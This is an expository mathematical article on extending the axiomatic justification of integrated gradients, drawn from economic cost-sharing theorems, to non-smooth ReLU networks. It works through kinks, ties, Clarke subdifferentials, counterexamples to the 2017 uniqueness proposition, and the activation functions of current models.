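# Extending cost-sharing axioms to non-differentiable and discontinuous functions such as ReLU networks

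## What do the cost-sharing theorems prove, and what do they assume about the function?

Cost sharing is the problem of dividing a joint cost among the parties whose demands created it. For example, departments may share a telephone system, or several products may come off one production line, and the total bill differs from the sum of what each party would have paid alone. Economists write down properties that a fair division should have, called axioms, and prove which rules satisfy all of them.

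Attribution is a similar problem in machine learning. A neural network turns many input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into an output, such as a score for "dog". An attribution method takes the difference between this output and the output for a reference input, and divides it among the input numbers.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced an attribution method called integrated gradients and justified it with a cost-sharing theorem from economics. Economists had proved their cost-sharing theorems for smooth cost functions, whose slopes exist everywhere and vary continuously. Most modern networks are continuous but have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly and has no single value, and some models have jumps. How much of the justification still holds for these models depends on what the theorems assume and where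 their proofs use those assumptions.

### From joint costs to network outputs

Suppose n agents demand quantities x₁, …, xₙ of some goods, and F(x) is the cost of meeting the demands x = (x₁, …, xₙ) together, with F(0) = 0. A cost-sharing rule divides F(x) into one share per agent. Economists often express the rule through prices. If good i has price pᵢ per unit, its share of the cost is xᵢpᵢ. In an early application, Cornell University adopted a scheme proposed by Billera, Heath and Raanan to bill telephone use internally (Samet and Tauman, 1982, *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*).

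For a network, F(x) is the output at the input x, and the quantity to divide is F(x) − F(x′), where the baseline x′ represents the absence of a signal. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for vision models and a vector of zeros for text models. Aᵢ(x, x′, F) denotes the share of input i. When x′ = 0 and F is a cost, this is the economists' problem.

The obvious way to divide a change in F among its inputs, multiplying each input's change by the slope of F at the final point, can give shares that add up to far more than the total change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm whose spending on a foreign good is the product of the amount bought, the price and the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from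 4 to 90. Slopes at the final point give shares of 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5.

A network can fail to be differentiable because of the components it is built from. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, takes a number z (usually a weighted sum of values from the layer before) and returns ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Its slope is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z, and it has no slope at z = 0. Max pooling, common in image networks, replaces a block of neighbouring values with the largest of them. The maximum of two values can be written using a ReLU, since max(y, z) = ReLU(y − z) + z, and it has a kink where y = z. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) uses this identity to treat both kinds of network together.

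Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. The output rises by 1 between a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 2, but the slope at x = 2 is 0, so the slope method gives x no credit.

### The axioms

The theorems draw on a small stock of axioms, and several of them go by different names in the two fields.

- **Completeness**, which economists call cost sharing or efficiency. The shares add up to the whole change: Σᵢ Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = F(x) − F(x′).
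- **Linearity.** The shares for a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sum of the shares: A(x, x′, aF + bG) = a·A(x, x′, F) + b·A(x, x′, G). **Additivity** is the case a = b = 1. If a cost splits into labour and raw materials, one may price the two separately and add.
- **Dummy.** If F does not depend on xᵢ, then Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = 0.
- **Non-decreasing positivity.** If F never falls as inputs move from x′ towards x, then Aᵢ(x, x′, F) ≥ 0 for every i. In cost sharing the axiom is plain positivity: when more output never costs less, no price is negative.
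- **Consistency.** Goods that enter the cost only through their sum get the same price as the single merged good. If F(x₁, …, xₙ) = G(x₁ + … + xₙ), then pᵢ(F, x) = p(G, x₁ + … + xₙ) for every i. Samet and Tauman's illustration is a factory for which a red car and a blue car cost the same to make: both should carry the price of a car.
- **Rescaling invariance.** Changing the units of an input does not change its share. If G(x) = F(λ₁x₁, …, λₙxₙ) with every λᵢ positive, then Aᵢ(x, 0, G) = Aᵢ((λ₁x₁, …, λₙxₙ), 0, F). The price per tonne is then a thousand times the price per kilogram.

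These axioms are not all independent. *Cost sharing* (Haimanko, 2001) derives dummy from rescaling invariance and a version of consistency that also covers merging a few goods within a longer list. Suppose the cost ignores good j, whose price is p, and we replace j with two goods. A unit of the first counts as 0.3 units of j, and a unit of the second as 0.7. Let the demand for each equal the old demand for j, so that the total in units of j is unchanged. By consistency and rescaling invariance, the new goods have prices 0.3p and 0.7p. But the cost ignores both goods, so they are interchangeable and must have equal prices. Hence 0.3p = 0.7p, so p = 0.

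### Path methods and integrated gradients

The cure for the slope method's errors is to add up slopes all the way from baseline to input. Choose a path γ(t) with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. In a short time dt input i moves by γᵢ′(t) dt and changes the output by its partial derivative times that movement. A path method credits input i with the total:

Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

For a smooth F, completeness follows from the chain rule, because at each t the n integrands sum to the rate of change of F(γ(t)). Linearity holds because differentiation and integration are linear. The dummy axiom holds because the partial derivative with respect to a dummy variable is zero everywhere.

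Integrated gradients is the path method of the straight line γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′):

IGᵢ(x, x′, F) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In cost sharing, this is called the Aumann-Shapley rule, after Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, whose work on games with a continuum of players inspired it. When x′ = 0, the price of good i is its average marginal cost as production of the whole order grows from zero to x in fixed proportions. On a real network, a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough.

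Both earlier failures now disappear. For the importing firm, the three shares are about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the slope is 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and 0 between x = 1 and x = 2, so the average slope is 1/2 and the share is 2 × 1/2 = 1. The slope is undefined at x = 1, but a single point does not affect the integral.

But different paths give different shares. For example, suppose F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), so the change to divide is 1. The partial derivatives are x₂² with respect to x₁ and 2x₁x₂ with respect to x₂.

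- Along the straight line both inputs equal t. The shares are ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3 and ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3.
- Raising x₁ first, the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0), where x₂ = 0 and the output never moves, so x₁ earns nothing. It then climbs from (1, 0) to (1, 1), where the second partial derivative is 2x₂, and x₂ earns ∫₀¹ 2t dt = 1. The shares are (0, 1).

Raising x₂ first gives (1, 0) by the same reasoning. The Shapley-Shubik rule averages over every order of raising the inputs one at a time, so here it gives (1/2, 1/2). All four divisions satisfy completeness, and all four come from rules that satisfy linearity and dummy. A path is monotone if no input reverses direction along it. An ensemble of monotone path methods averages over a probability distribution on such paths, which may depend on x and x′ but not on F.

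### The axioms that single out the straight line

In 1982, Billera and Heath (*Allocation of Shared Costs*) and Mirman and Tauman (*Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*) independently proved that only the Aumann-Shapley rule satisfies a certain set of axioms. Samet and Tauman state the theorem for continuously differentiable cost functions F with F(0) = 0. On this class, exactly one price mechanism satisfies cost sharing, additivity, positivity, consistency and rescaling invariance, and its prices are pᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(tx) dt.

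Consistency is a large part of what singles out the Aumann-Shapley rule. Let the cost be (x₁ + x₂)³ and the demands 1 and 2. Consistency treats the two goods as one because cost depends only on their total. The 3 units cost 27, or 9 each, so the shares must be 9 and 18. The Aumann-Shapley rule, which follows the straight line from zero to the demands, gives these shares. The Shapley-Shubik rule instead charges the first agent 10, the average of 1 (going first) and 27 − 8 = 19 (going second), and the other agent 17. Friedman and Moulin prove a related result in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*: scale invariance and average-cost pricing for homogeneous goods together characterise the Aumann-Shapley rule among additive rules that satisfy dummy.

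Samet and Tauman's proof uses smoothness in its first and last steps. It begins with a single good. Additivity and positivity make the price a positive linear function of the marginal-cost curve. Because that curve is continuous, the Riesz representation theorem gives the price as ∫ F′(tx) dμ(t) for some fixed weighting μ of the points t between 0 and 1. The proof then turns to costs of several goods of the form (n₁x₁ + … + nₘxₘ)ˡ. Each is a one-good cost after a change of units, so rescaling invariance and consistency carry the formula over with the same μ. Every polynomial can be built from sums and differences of such powers, so the formula holds for all polynomials. Finally, polynomials can approximate any continuously differentiable function and its partial derivatives arbitrarily closely, and positivity guarantees that close approximations have close prices, so the formula extends to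 all such functions.

The proof has not yet used cost sharing, and μ is still undetermined. Putting all of μ's weight at t = 1 gives marginal-cost pricing. For x₁x₂² at (1, 1), the prices are then 1 and 2, so revenue is 3 for a bundle that costs 1. Cost sharing requires revenue to equal cost, and if this holds for every one-good function, μ must be uniform.

The last approximation in the proof requires polynomials whose slopes are uniformly close to the function's slope, which is impossible for a ReLU. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink, while a polynomial's slope is continuous and so must be off by about a half or more somewhere near the kink. The proof therefore covers only smooth functions, and it doesn't settle whether the theorem itself fails for others.

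Economists noticed the restriction early because the cost functions they study often have kinks. In *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) point out that the 1982 papers do not cover the minimum cost of shipping goods from depots to destinations, which is piecewise linear in the quantities. They extend the theorem to that case. Haimanko observes more generally that a firm that always picks its cheapest mix of inputs will typically have a cost function with kinks.

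### Friedman's theorem on all path methods

Machine learning adopted a different, more general result from Friedman (2004), *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*. Friedman dropped consistency and rescaling invariance and showed that a cost-sharing rule satisfies completeness, additivity and dummy if and only if it is an ensemble of monotone path methods. He had already shown in a working paper, *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing*, that additivity and dummy lead to possibly infinite mixtures of path rules. Many rules therefore satisfy the three mild axioms, but all of them consist of integrated partial derivatives.

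One direction is easy, since each path method satisfies the three axioms and averaging preserves them. For the other direction, *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives a lemma that helps explain why derivatives appear. Suppose F and G have the same partial derivative in xᵢ everywhere. Then F − G does not depend on xᵢ, so by dummy its share for input i is zero, and by linearity F and G give input i the same share. Under any rule satisfying these two axioms, input i's share can therefore depend on F only through ∂F/∂xᵢ. It remains to show that this dependence is an average over monotone paths.

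Lundstrom and colleagues also describe Friedman's setting. Every cost function is continuously differentiable, non-decreasing in each demand, and zero at the origin. The baseline is always zero demand, and a rule, by definition, returns only non-negative shares.

That last condition is easy to miss because it is in the definition of a rule and not among the three axioms, but Friedman's theorem depends on it. In the 1982 theorem its counterpart, positivity, is itself an axiom, and Samet and Tauman allow costs that sometimes fall as output grows.

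### The transfer to deep networks

Sun and Sundararajan had been careful about this step in 2011. They noted that attribution has two endpoints while cost sharing has one, that the function need not be monotone, and that negative shares can make sense. They offered a counterpart of Friedman's theorem for attribution only as a conjecture ("we suspect that an analogue of this result also holds"), and none of their formal results depend on it.

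Six years later, Sundararajan and colleagues stated this suspicion as a proposition: path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy linearity, completeness, dummy (which they call Sensitivity(b)) and implementation invariance, which requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. They credit the theorem and its proof to Friedman. Their own argument is a short remark that cost sharing "corresponds to the attribution problem with the benchmark fixed at the zero vector" and that implementation invariance is implicit in economics because economists work with the cost function itself. In it, they do not mention any of Friedman's conditions on the function or the shares.

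| Condition in Friedman's theorem | Why it is natural for costs | Does a ReLU network meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline is zero | The comparison is with no demand | Only if the user picks that baseline |
| F is zero at the baseline | No demand, no cost | Usually not |
| F is non-decreasing | More output cannot cost less | No, since weights can be negative |
| Shares are non-negative | Nobody earns money by placing an order | No, since outputs can fall |
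| F is continuously differentiable | A simplification, often false for real costs | No, it has a kink wherever a unit switches on |

A change of coordinates handles the first two rows. We measure each input by its change from the baseline and subtract the constant F(x′) from the output. By the dummy axiom, subtracting a constant doesn't affect any share. Sun and Sundararajan warn against skipping the change of coordinates and instead solving two cost-sharing problems, one from 0 to x and one from 0 to x′, and taking the difference. For example, let F = x₁x₂, with baseline (1, 0) and input (1, 1). The straight line from the origin to (1, 1) gives x₁ and x₂ shares of 1/2 each, and the line from the origin to (1, 0) gives them both 0. The difference therefore gives x₁ half the credit, even though x₁ is 1 in both the baseline and the input.

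The assumptions in the rows on monotone costs and non-negative shares can fail even for a single neuron. Let F = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line between them, the gradient is (1, −1) at every point after the start, so integrated gradients gives shares of 2 and −1. The negative share is sensible because x₂ lowers the output, but Friedman's theorem doesn't cover such functions or rules. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the 2017 proposition is false as stated, using a counterexample in which an input reverses direction along the path. They repair the proposition for smooth functions by adding non-decreasing positivity to the axioms.

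Sundararajan and colleagues address differentiability in a footnote to their proposition on completeness. They require F to be continuous and its partial derivatives to be discontinuous only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, and note that networks of sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling operators qualify. Their uniqueness proposition has no such footnote. The condition also does not quite guarantee completeness, because a path through a space of two or more dimensions has no volume either and can lie entirely inside the set where the derivatives are discontinuous. Samet, Tauman and Zang encountered this problem in 1984 with the cost function max(x₁, x₂) and equal demands, where the Aumann-Shapley formula cannot be applied.

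Newer work still commonly assumes smoothness. In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) take the path as given, for instance one that a generative model traces from noise to an image, and prove that the path integral is the only way to divide the change along it that satisfies their axioms. Besides completeness, linearity and a version of dummy, they assume that the shares do not depend on the speed of travel along the path, and that input i's share depends on F only through the product hᵢ(t) = (∂F/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t). They also assume that, for any such hᵢ, the class of functions contains one with the same product for input i and zero for every other input. The theorem covers only scores that are continuously differentiable on an open set around the path. For a ReLU network, hᵢ may not exist at a kink, and if the path stays in kinks for a stretch, the main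 axiom makes input i's share depend on hᵢ where it does not exist.

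## When does a kink on the path leave an attribution undefined?

A path method needs the model's partial derivatives at almost every point on the path from baseline to input. Missing derivatives at a single point where the path crosses a kink do not affect the integral, but if the path stays in kinks for a stretch of positive length, the derivatives are missing throughout and the formula may be undefined. Such a stretch is called a tie because, in the most common case, two quantities inside a maximum are exactly equal along it.

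### Where the kinks are

Each ReLU in a network either passes its input along unchanged (on) or outputs zero (off). When every ReLU's state is fixed, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The inputs that produce a given on-off pattern satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so they fill a region with flat sides. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so its graph consists of finitely many flat pieces that meet along the regions' boundaries. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a deep ReLU network as a continuous piecewise affine function. The gradient is constant inside each region, and kinks can occur only on the boundaries.

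A network can be smooth at a boundary where its units switch on or off, because whether a kink exists depends only on the function the network computes. For example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z for every z, so it is smooth at z = 0 even though both units switch there.

In a pure ReLU network the kinks lie in finitely many hyperplanes (lines in two dimensions, planes in three), so they have no volume. Networks that also contain sigmoids or other curved functions can have curved kinks. Lundstrom and colleagues prove by induction over the layers that these have no volume either. Their proof uses the fact that, within a ball, an analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series near every point) is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume.

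Suppose that the outputs of the first k layers are analytic outside a set without volume. If the next layer is analytic, its outputs are analytic outside the same set. If the next layer instead takes the maximum of two earlier outputs f and g, consider a point near which both are analytic:

- If f and g differ at the point, then by continuity the same one is larger throughout a small ball around it. The maximum equals that one in the ball and is analytic.
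- If f and g are equal throughout a small ball, the maximum equals both of them there and is again analytic.
- If f and g are equal at the point but not throughout any ball around it, a new kink can appear. But f − g is then an analytic function that is zero at the point without being zero all around it, and such points have no volume.

Countably many balls cover the region where f and g are analytic, and a countable union of sets with zero volume also has zero volume. The argument also covers ReLU, which is the case g = 0, and the maximum of many values, which is a chain of two-way maxima.

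With probability one, the function therefore has a gradient at an input drawn from a continuous distribution. But a path can still lie entirely on kinks, as in the example of Samet, Tauman and Zang.

Lerma and Lucas (2021) show in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that continuity does not guarantee completeness, even in one dimension, where no path can run along a kink. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 at almost every point. Integrating the slope gives 0, while the change is 1. The staircase meets the condition that Sundararajan and colleagues put in their footnote on completeness, so that condition needs to be strengthened to Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant K, moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than Kd. ReLU networks have this property. Lerma and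 Lucas prove completeness for every Lipschitz function on every smooth path, provided that the function is differentiable at almost every moment along the path. This condition excludes ties, where the path runs along a kink.

### Crossing a kink and running along one

For F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1), both inputs equal t on the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), so the unit receives 3t − 1 and switches on at t = 1/3. The gradient is (0, 0) before that point and (1, 2) after it. Integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 and x₂ a share of 2 × 2/3 = 4/3, which add up to F(1, 1) = 2. The value assigned to the gradient at t = 1/3 does not affect these shares.

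A unit in the first layer receives a weighted sum z of the inputs plus a constant, and its kink is at z = 0. On a straight path z changes at a constant rate, so the path can run along the kink, rather than just crossing it, only if z is zero at both the baseline and the input. This is very unlikely if the weights and pixel values have no special structure. In deeper layers of a ReLU network, z changes at a constant rate only between the points where earlier units switch on or off, so the path can run along a unit's kink only if z is zero at both ends of one of these intervals.

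The function max(x₁, x₂) meets this condition. Its kink is the line x₁ = x₂, which contains the whole straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At a point (t, t) on this path, raising x₁ by a small h raises the maximum by h, while lowering x₁ by h leaves the maximum at t because x₂ still equals t. The slope in x₁ is therefore 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so the partial derivative does not exist, and the same holds for x₂. As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out, the path method along the diagonal is undefined for this function.

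Along the diagonal, the output equals t at the point (t, t), so it rises steadily from 0 to 1, but there is no way to divide that rise between two inputs that move together. A path that raises x₁ first and x₂ second touches the diagonal only at its two ends, and it gives x₁ all the credit. Whether a tie leaves the attribution undefined therefore depends on the path as well as the function.

### Ties in image networks

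Image networks produce ties because a convolutional layer applies the same set of weights, called a filter, to every patch of the image. Global max pooling then keeps only the strongest response. Suppose a photograph contains two identical patches, such as two panes of a window, and the baseline is black. At time t on the straight path, every pixel has t times its final brightness, so the two patches are still identical and the filter responds to them equally. This is true for any weights, so training does not remove the tie.

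In one example, a filter computes ReLU(p + q − 1) for the two pixels p and q in each of two patches, and the output is the larger of the two responses. All four pixels increase together from 0 to 1 as t does. Both responses stay at 0 until t = 1/2 and then rise together to 1, so the output does too. From t = 1/2 onwards, brightening any one pixel would raise the output, but darkening it would not lower the output, because the other patch still supplies the maximum. The output therefore has no partial derivative with respect to any of the four pixels during the second half of the path, where all of its change occurs.

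Digital images usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so pixels often have exactly the same value. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, notes that max pooling receives identical values in areas of uniform colour, especially at the edges of images, citing the handwritten digits of MNIST as an example. If the baseline is black, all the pixels in a pooling window over a uniformly bright area tie along the entire path. The tied pixels in a small window are neighbours, so the choice between them barely alters a heat map. With global pooling, the tied patches may be on opposite sides of the picture.

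A tie among pixels that do not change between the baseline and the input leaves the attribution well defined. Suppose that a patch is black in both images, and that a unit without a constant term reads only this patch. The unit receives zero along the whole path, so it stays at its kink. But each pixel's share is its change in value multiplied by an average slope. Pixels in the patch do not change, and the slopes on either side of the kink are finite, so their shares through this unit are zero whichever slope is chosen. The choice does not affect pixels outside the patch either, because changing them leaves the unit at zero. Much of an MNIST image is background that is black in both the baseline and the input, so ties among these pixels do not make the attribution undefined.

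Suppose an edge-detecting unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and both pixels brighten together from 0 to 1. The input to the ReLU is zero along the whole path, so the output never changes. But because the pixels do change, their shares depend on slopes that do not exist at the kink. Completeness requires only that the two shares sum to zero. An exact tie like this needs weights that add up to exactly zero, which is rare in a trained filter, whereas identical patches tie under max pooling for every filter.

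### What a tie leaves undetermined

A function with a kink at x still has gradients at nearby points, and these restrict what its slope at x could reasonably be. The Clarke subdifferential at x is the set of all limits of these gradients along sequences of points approaching x, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at zero, the limits are 0 and 1, so the subdifferential is the whole interval from 0 to 1. For max(x₁, x₂) on the diagonal, the limits are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the subdifferential contains every vector (λ, 1 − λ) with λ between 0 and 1. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) shows that, for any continuous piecewise-linear function, the subdifferential at a boundary point consists of the weighted averages of the gradients of the pieces that meet there. Where the gradient exists and is continuous, it is the only member of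 the subdifferential.

Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, prove a chain rule for such sets. They study rules that attach a closed and bounded set of candidate gradients to each point. The rule is a conservative field if the integral around every closed loop is zero, whichever candidates one picks along the way. For a function F with a conservative field, and for every path γ in a broad class that includes all piecewise smooth ones, they show that at almost every moment t

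(d/dt) F(γ(t)) = v · γ′(t) for every candidate v at γ(t).

The Clarke subdifferential is a conservative field for every Lipschitz function whose graph can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. This class includes ReLU networks, and a wider version of the result covers networks that also contain sigmoids or exponentials. Lipschitz continuity alone is not enough. Bolte and Pauwels recall earlier work showing that typical Lipschitz functions, in a precise sense of "typical", violate the chain rule, although most functions in applications obey it.

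Suppose a straight path runs along the boundary between two linear pieces, w₁ · x + b₁ and w₂ · x + b₂. Because the network is continuous, both formulas give the same value at every point of the boundary. They therefore change at the same rate along the path, which means w₁ · (x − x′) = w₂ · (x − x′). Any weighted average of w₁ and w₂ also gives this rate. The two gradients can give different rates only in directions that leave the boundary.

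Completeness follows at once. Choose a candidate v(t) at each moment, in any way regular enough to have an integral, and give input i the share ∫₀¹ vᵢ(t) γᵢ′(t) dt. The shares add up to the integral of v(t) · γ′(t), which by the chain rule is F(x) − F(x′). So a tie never puts the total in doubt. It leaves open only the split, and the Clarke subdifferential confines the split to a range:

| Function, with every input going from 0 to 1 | Candidates during the tie | Shares, for a constant λ from 0 to 1 |
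|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂) | (λ, 1 − λ) | λ and 1 − λ |
| Edge detector ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | (λ, −λ) | λ and −λ |
| Two identical patches of two pixels | (λ, λ, 1 − λ, 1 − λ) | λ/2 for each left pixel, (1 − λ)/2 for each right pixel |

Letting λ vary along the path adds no new splits, because the attributions depend only on its average. In the last row, the tie leaves the split between the two patches undetermined, but the two pixels within a patch always get equal shares.

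Completeness is a weak test of such a choice, because even unreasonable gradients can pass it. Such gradients can arise when one chooses a slope separately for each unit and multiplies the slopes through the network. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work on optimisation, gives the example |t| − |t|, which is zero everywhere. Choosing the slope 1 for the first absolute value at t = 0 and −1 for the second gives a derivative of 1 − (−1) = 2 instead of 0. If the path only crosses t = 0, this error occurs at a single point and does not change the attribution.

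With two inputs, the error can persist along the whole path. Let F = |x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|, which is again zero everywhere, and let the path be the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The same pair of choices gives the gradient (2, −2) throughout, so the shares are 2 and −2. They add up to zero, as completeness requires. Bolte and Pauwels prove that the total must be correct, because combining conservative fields unit by unit yields another conservative field. But F depends on neither input, so the shares violate the dummy axiom. The Clarke subdifferential of the whole function contains only (0, 0), which gives the correct shares. Software computes gradients unit by unit, so its treatment of ties can affect the individual shares.

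### How attributions jump near a tie

Exact ties are rare outside structured cases such as repeated patches, but they also affect nearby inputs. Let F = |x₁ − x₂| with baseline (0, 0), and let e be a small positive number.

- At the input (1, 1 + e), x₂ is larger than x₁ along the whole path, so F = x₂ − x₁ and the gradient is (−1, 1). The shares are −1 and 1 + e.
- At the input (1, 1 − e), x₁ is larger, so the gradient is (1, −1). The shares are 1 and −1 + e.

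In both cases the shares add up to e, the correct change in output. The two inputs are only 2e apart, but the first share differs by 2 between them however small e is, so the share is not a continuous function of the input, and therefore not Lipschitz. At (1, 1), the Clarke candidates (μ, −μ), with μ from −1 to 1, allow every share between the two values.

Lundstrom and colleagues use this function to prove that integrated gradients can fail to be Lipschitz when the model contains ReLU or max units. Their proof swaps the two signs, assigning +1 to the input with the larger x₂, but the gap of 2 and the conclusion are correct. They also prove that integrated gradients are Lipschitz for smooth models. If every partial derivative is at most M in size, the gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, and input i ranges over an interval of width r, then the share of input i is Lipschitz with constant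 at most M + rL/2. The first term arises because the distance input i moves along the path changes, and the second because the whole path shifts. The second term has a factor of 1/2 because a shift of d in the input moves the point at time t by td, which averages d/2 over the path. At a kink the gradient changes abruptly, so no finite L exists.

For a ReLU network, such jumps in the shares occur only at ties. If the path to x has no tie, almost every point on it lies inside a linear piece. A small enough shift in x keeps such a point in the same piece, so the gradient there stays the same. As the shift shrinks, the length of the path where the gradient changes goes to zero. The gradients are also bounded, so the shares change continuously.

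In the two-patch image, brightening one pixel of the left patch by 1 per cent gives that patch the stronger response from the moment it switches on, so it receives all of the credit, 1.01, and the right patch gets none. Brightening a pixel of the right patch instead moves all of the credit there. In both cases the formula is defined and the output is 1.01. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists among the known failures of attribution methods that an adversary can produce arbitrary explanations while hardly changing the prediction. When two responses are nearly tied, an adversary can do a simple version of this without searching for a clever perturbation.

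### Which current models have kinks

ReLU is still very common in deep learning, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, but large language models have mostly moved to smooth units. *Prox* (2026) reports that gated units have largely replaced ReLU and its smooth relative GELU in these models' feed-forward layers. The most widely adopted gated unit is SwiGLU, which *Prox* finds in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. SwiGLU multiplies one weighted sum of the inputs by a smooth function of another, SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose graph looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. The image encoder in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also uses SwiGLU.

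Nemotron-3 instead uses squared ReLU, according to *Training nGPT* (2026), which adopts the same architecture. The derivative of ReLU(z)² is 2·ReLU(z), which is continuous and equals zero at z = 0. Only the second derivative jumps, so squared ReLU is continuously differentiable, as the theorems for smooth functions require.

SwiGLU's output grows roughly with the square of its input, which can destabilise training. One remedy is to clip values that exceed a threshold c, but this brings kinks back, because min(z, c) has a kink at z = c. *PowLU* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a clipped version of SwiGLU, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) favours clipping activations in a model with many specialised subnetworks. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that well-behaved activations rarely exceed the threshold, so most paths would seldom meet these kinks. A tie would require an activation to stay exactly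 at the threshold for part of the path.

Jiang and colleagues propose PowLU, a gentler alternative to clipping, and prove that it is differentiable at zero when both of its factors receive the same input. But in training they give the factors different weighted sums, x₁ and x₂, and compute x₁·f(x₂). For negative x₂, f is SiLU, whose slope at zero is 1/2. For positive x₂, with their setting of m = 3, f is approximately x₂³/2 near zero, so its slope there is 0. The trained unit therefore has a kink at x₂ = 0 whenever x₁ is not zero.

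Other current models contain ReLUs that can cause a jump in the output instead of a kink. To save computation on long texts, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) scores blocks of earlier text with a weighted sum of ReLUs, and one part of its attention mechanism uses only a fixed number of the highest-scoring blocks. The scores affect the output only through this selection. When a small change in the input makes one block overtake another at the cutoff, the model attends to a different block and its output can jump. Integrating gradients along the path misses this jump, so no choice of gradient can restore completeness.

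## Can the path-method theorem be recovered for ReLU networks?

Kinks are only one obstacle to applying Friedman's theorem to neural networks. The 2017 proposition, that only path methods satisfy linearity, completeness, dummy and implementation invariance, fails even for x₁x₂, which is smooth everywhere. Adding one axiom makes the proposition true for smooth networks, and the resulting theorem extends to networks with ReLU units and max pooling as long as the paths have no ties. At a tie, the axioms allow a range of shares.

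### A counterexample without kinks

Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). Lundstrom and colleagues take a path that runs in straight lines from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), then to (1, 0). The partial derivative of F is x₂ with respect to x₁ and x₁ with respect to x₂.

- From (0, 0) to (0, 1), only x₂ moves. Its slope is x₁ = 0, so it earns nothing.
- From (0, 1) to (1, 1), x₁ rises by 1 while its slope is x₂ = 1, so it earns 1.
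- From (1, 1) to (1, 0), x₂ falls by 1 while its slope is x₁ = 1, so it earns −1.

The shares are (1, −1), which add up to 0, the change in F. Like every path method, this one satisfies all four axioms of the 2017 proposition. But no ensemble of monotone path methods gives these shares. Since x₂ starts and ends at 0 and cannot reverse direction along a monotone path, it must stay at 0. F is then 0 along the whole path, so both shares are 0.

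The detour can even give all the credit to an input whose value is the same at both endpoints. For F = x₁ − x₁x₂, with the same endpoints and the same path, linearity gives shares of (1, 0) − (1, −1) = (0, 1). Only x₁ differs between the endpoints, yet x₂ receives the whole change in output, from 0 to 1. This violates Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom Sensitivity(a), which requires a non-zero share for an input that is the only one to differ when the output changes. They remark that completeness implies this axiom, but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is true for monotone paths and not for paths in general.

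Whether the example refutes the 2017 proposition depends on what counts as a path method. The 2017 paper describes paths that interpolate monotonically and draws only monotone ones, but its formal definition requires only a smooth path. If the paths must be monotone, the detour is a counterexample. Otherwise, Friedman's theorem does not support the proposition, because the theorem is about monotone paths. Under either definition, the proposition must also allow averages of path methods.

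In their 2011 paper, Sun and Sundararajan define path methods as monotone. Their axioms include Conditional Nonnegativity, which requires an input's share to be nonnegative if the input rises and the function is non-decreasing in that input over the region between the two endpoints. The 2017 proposition has no such axiom.

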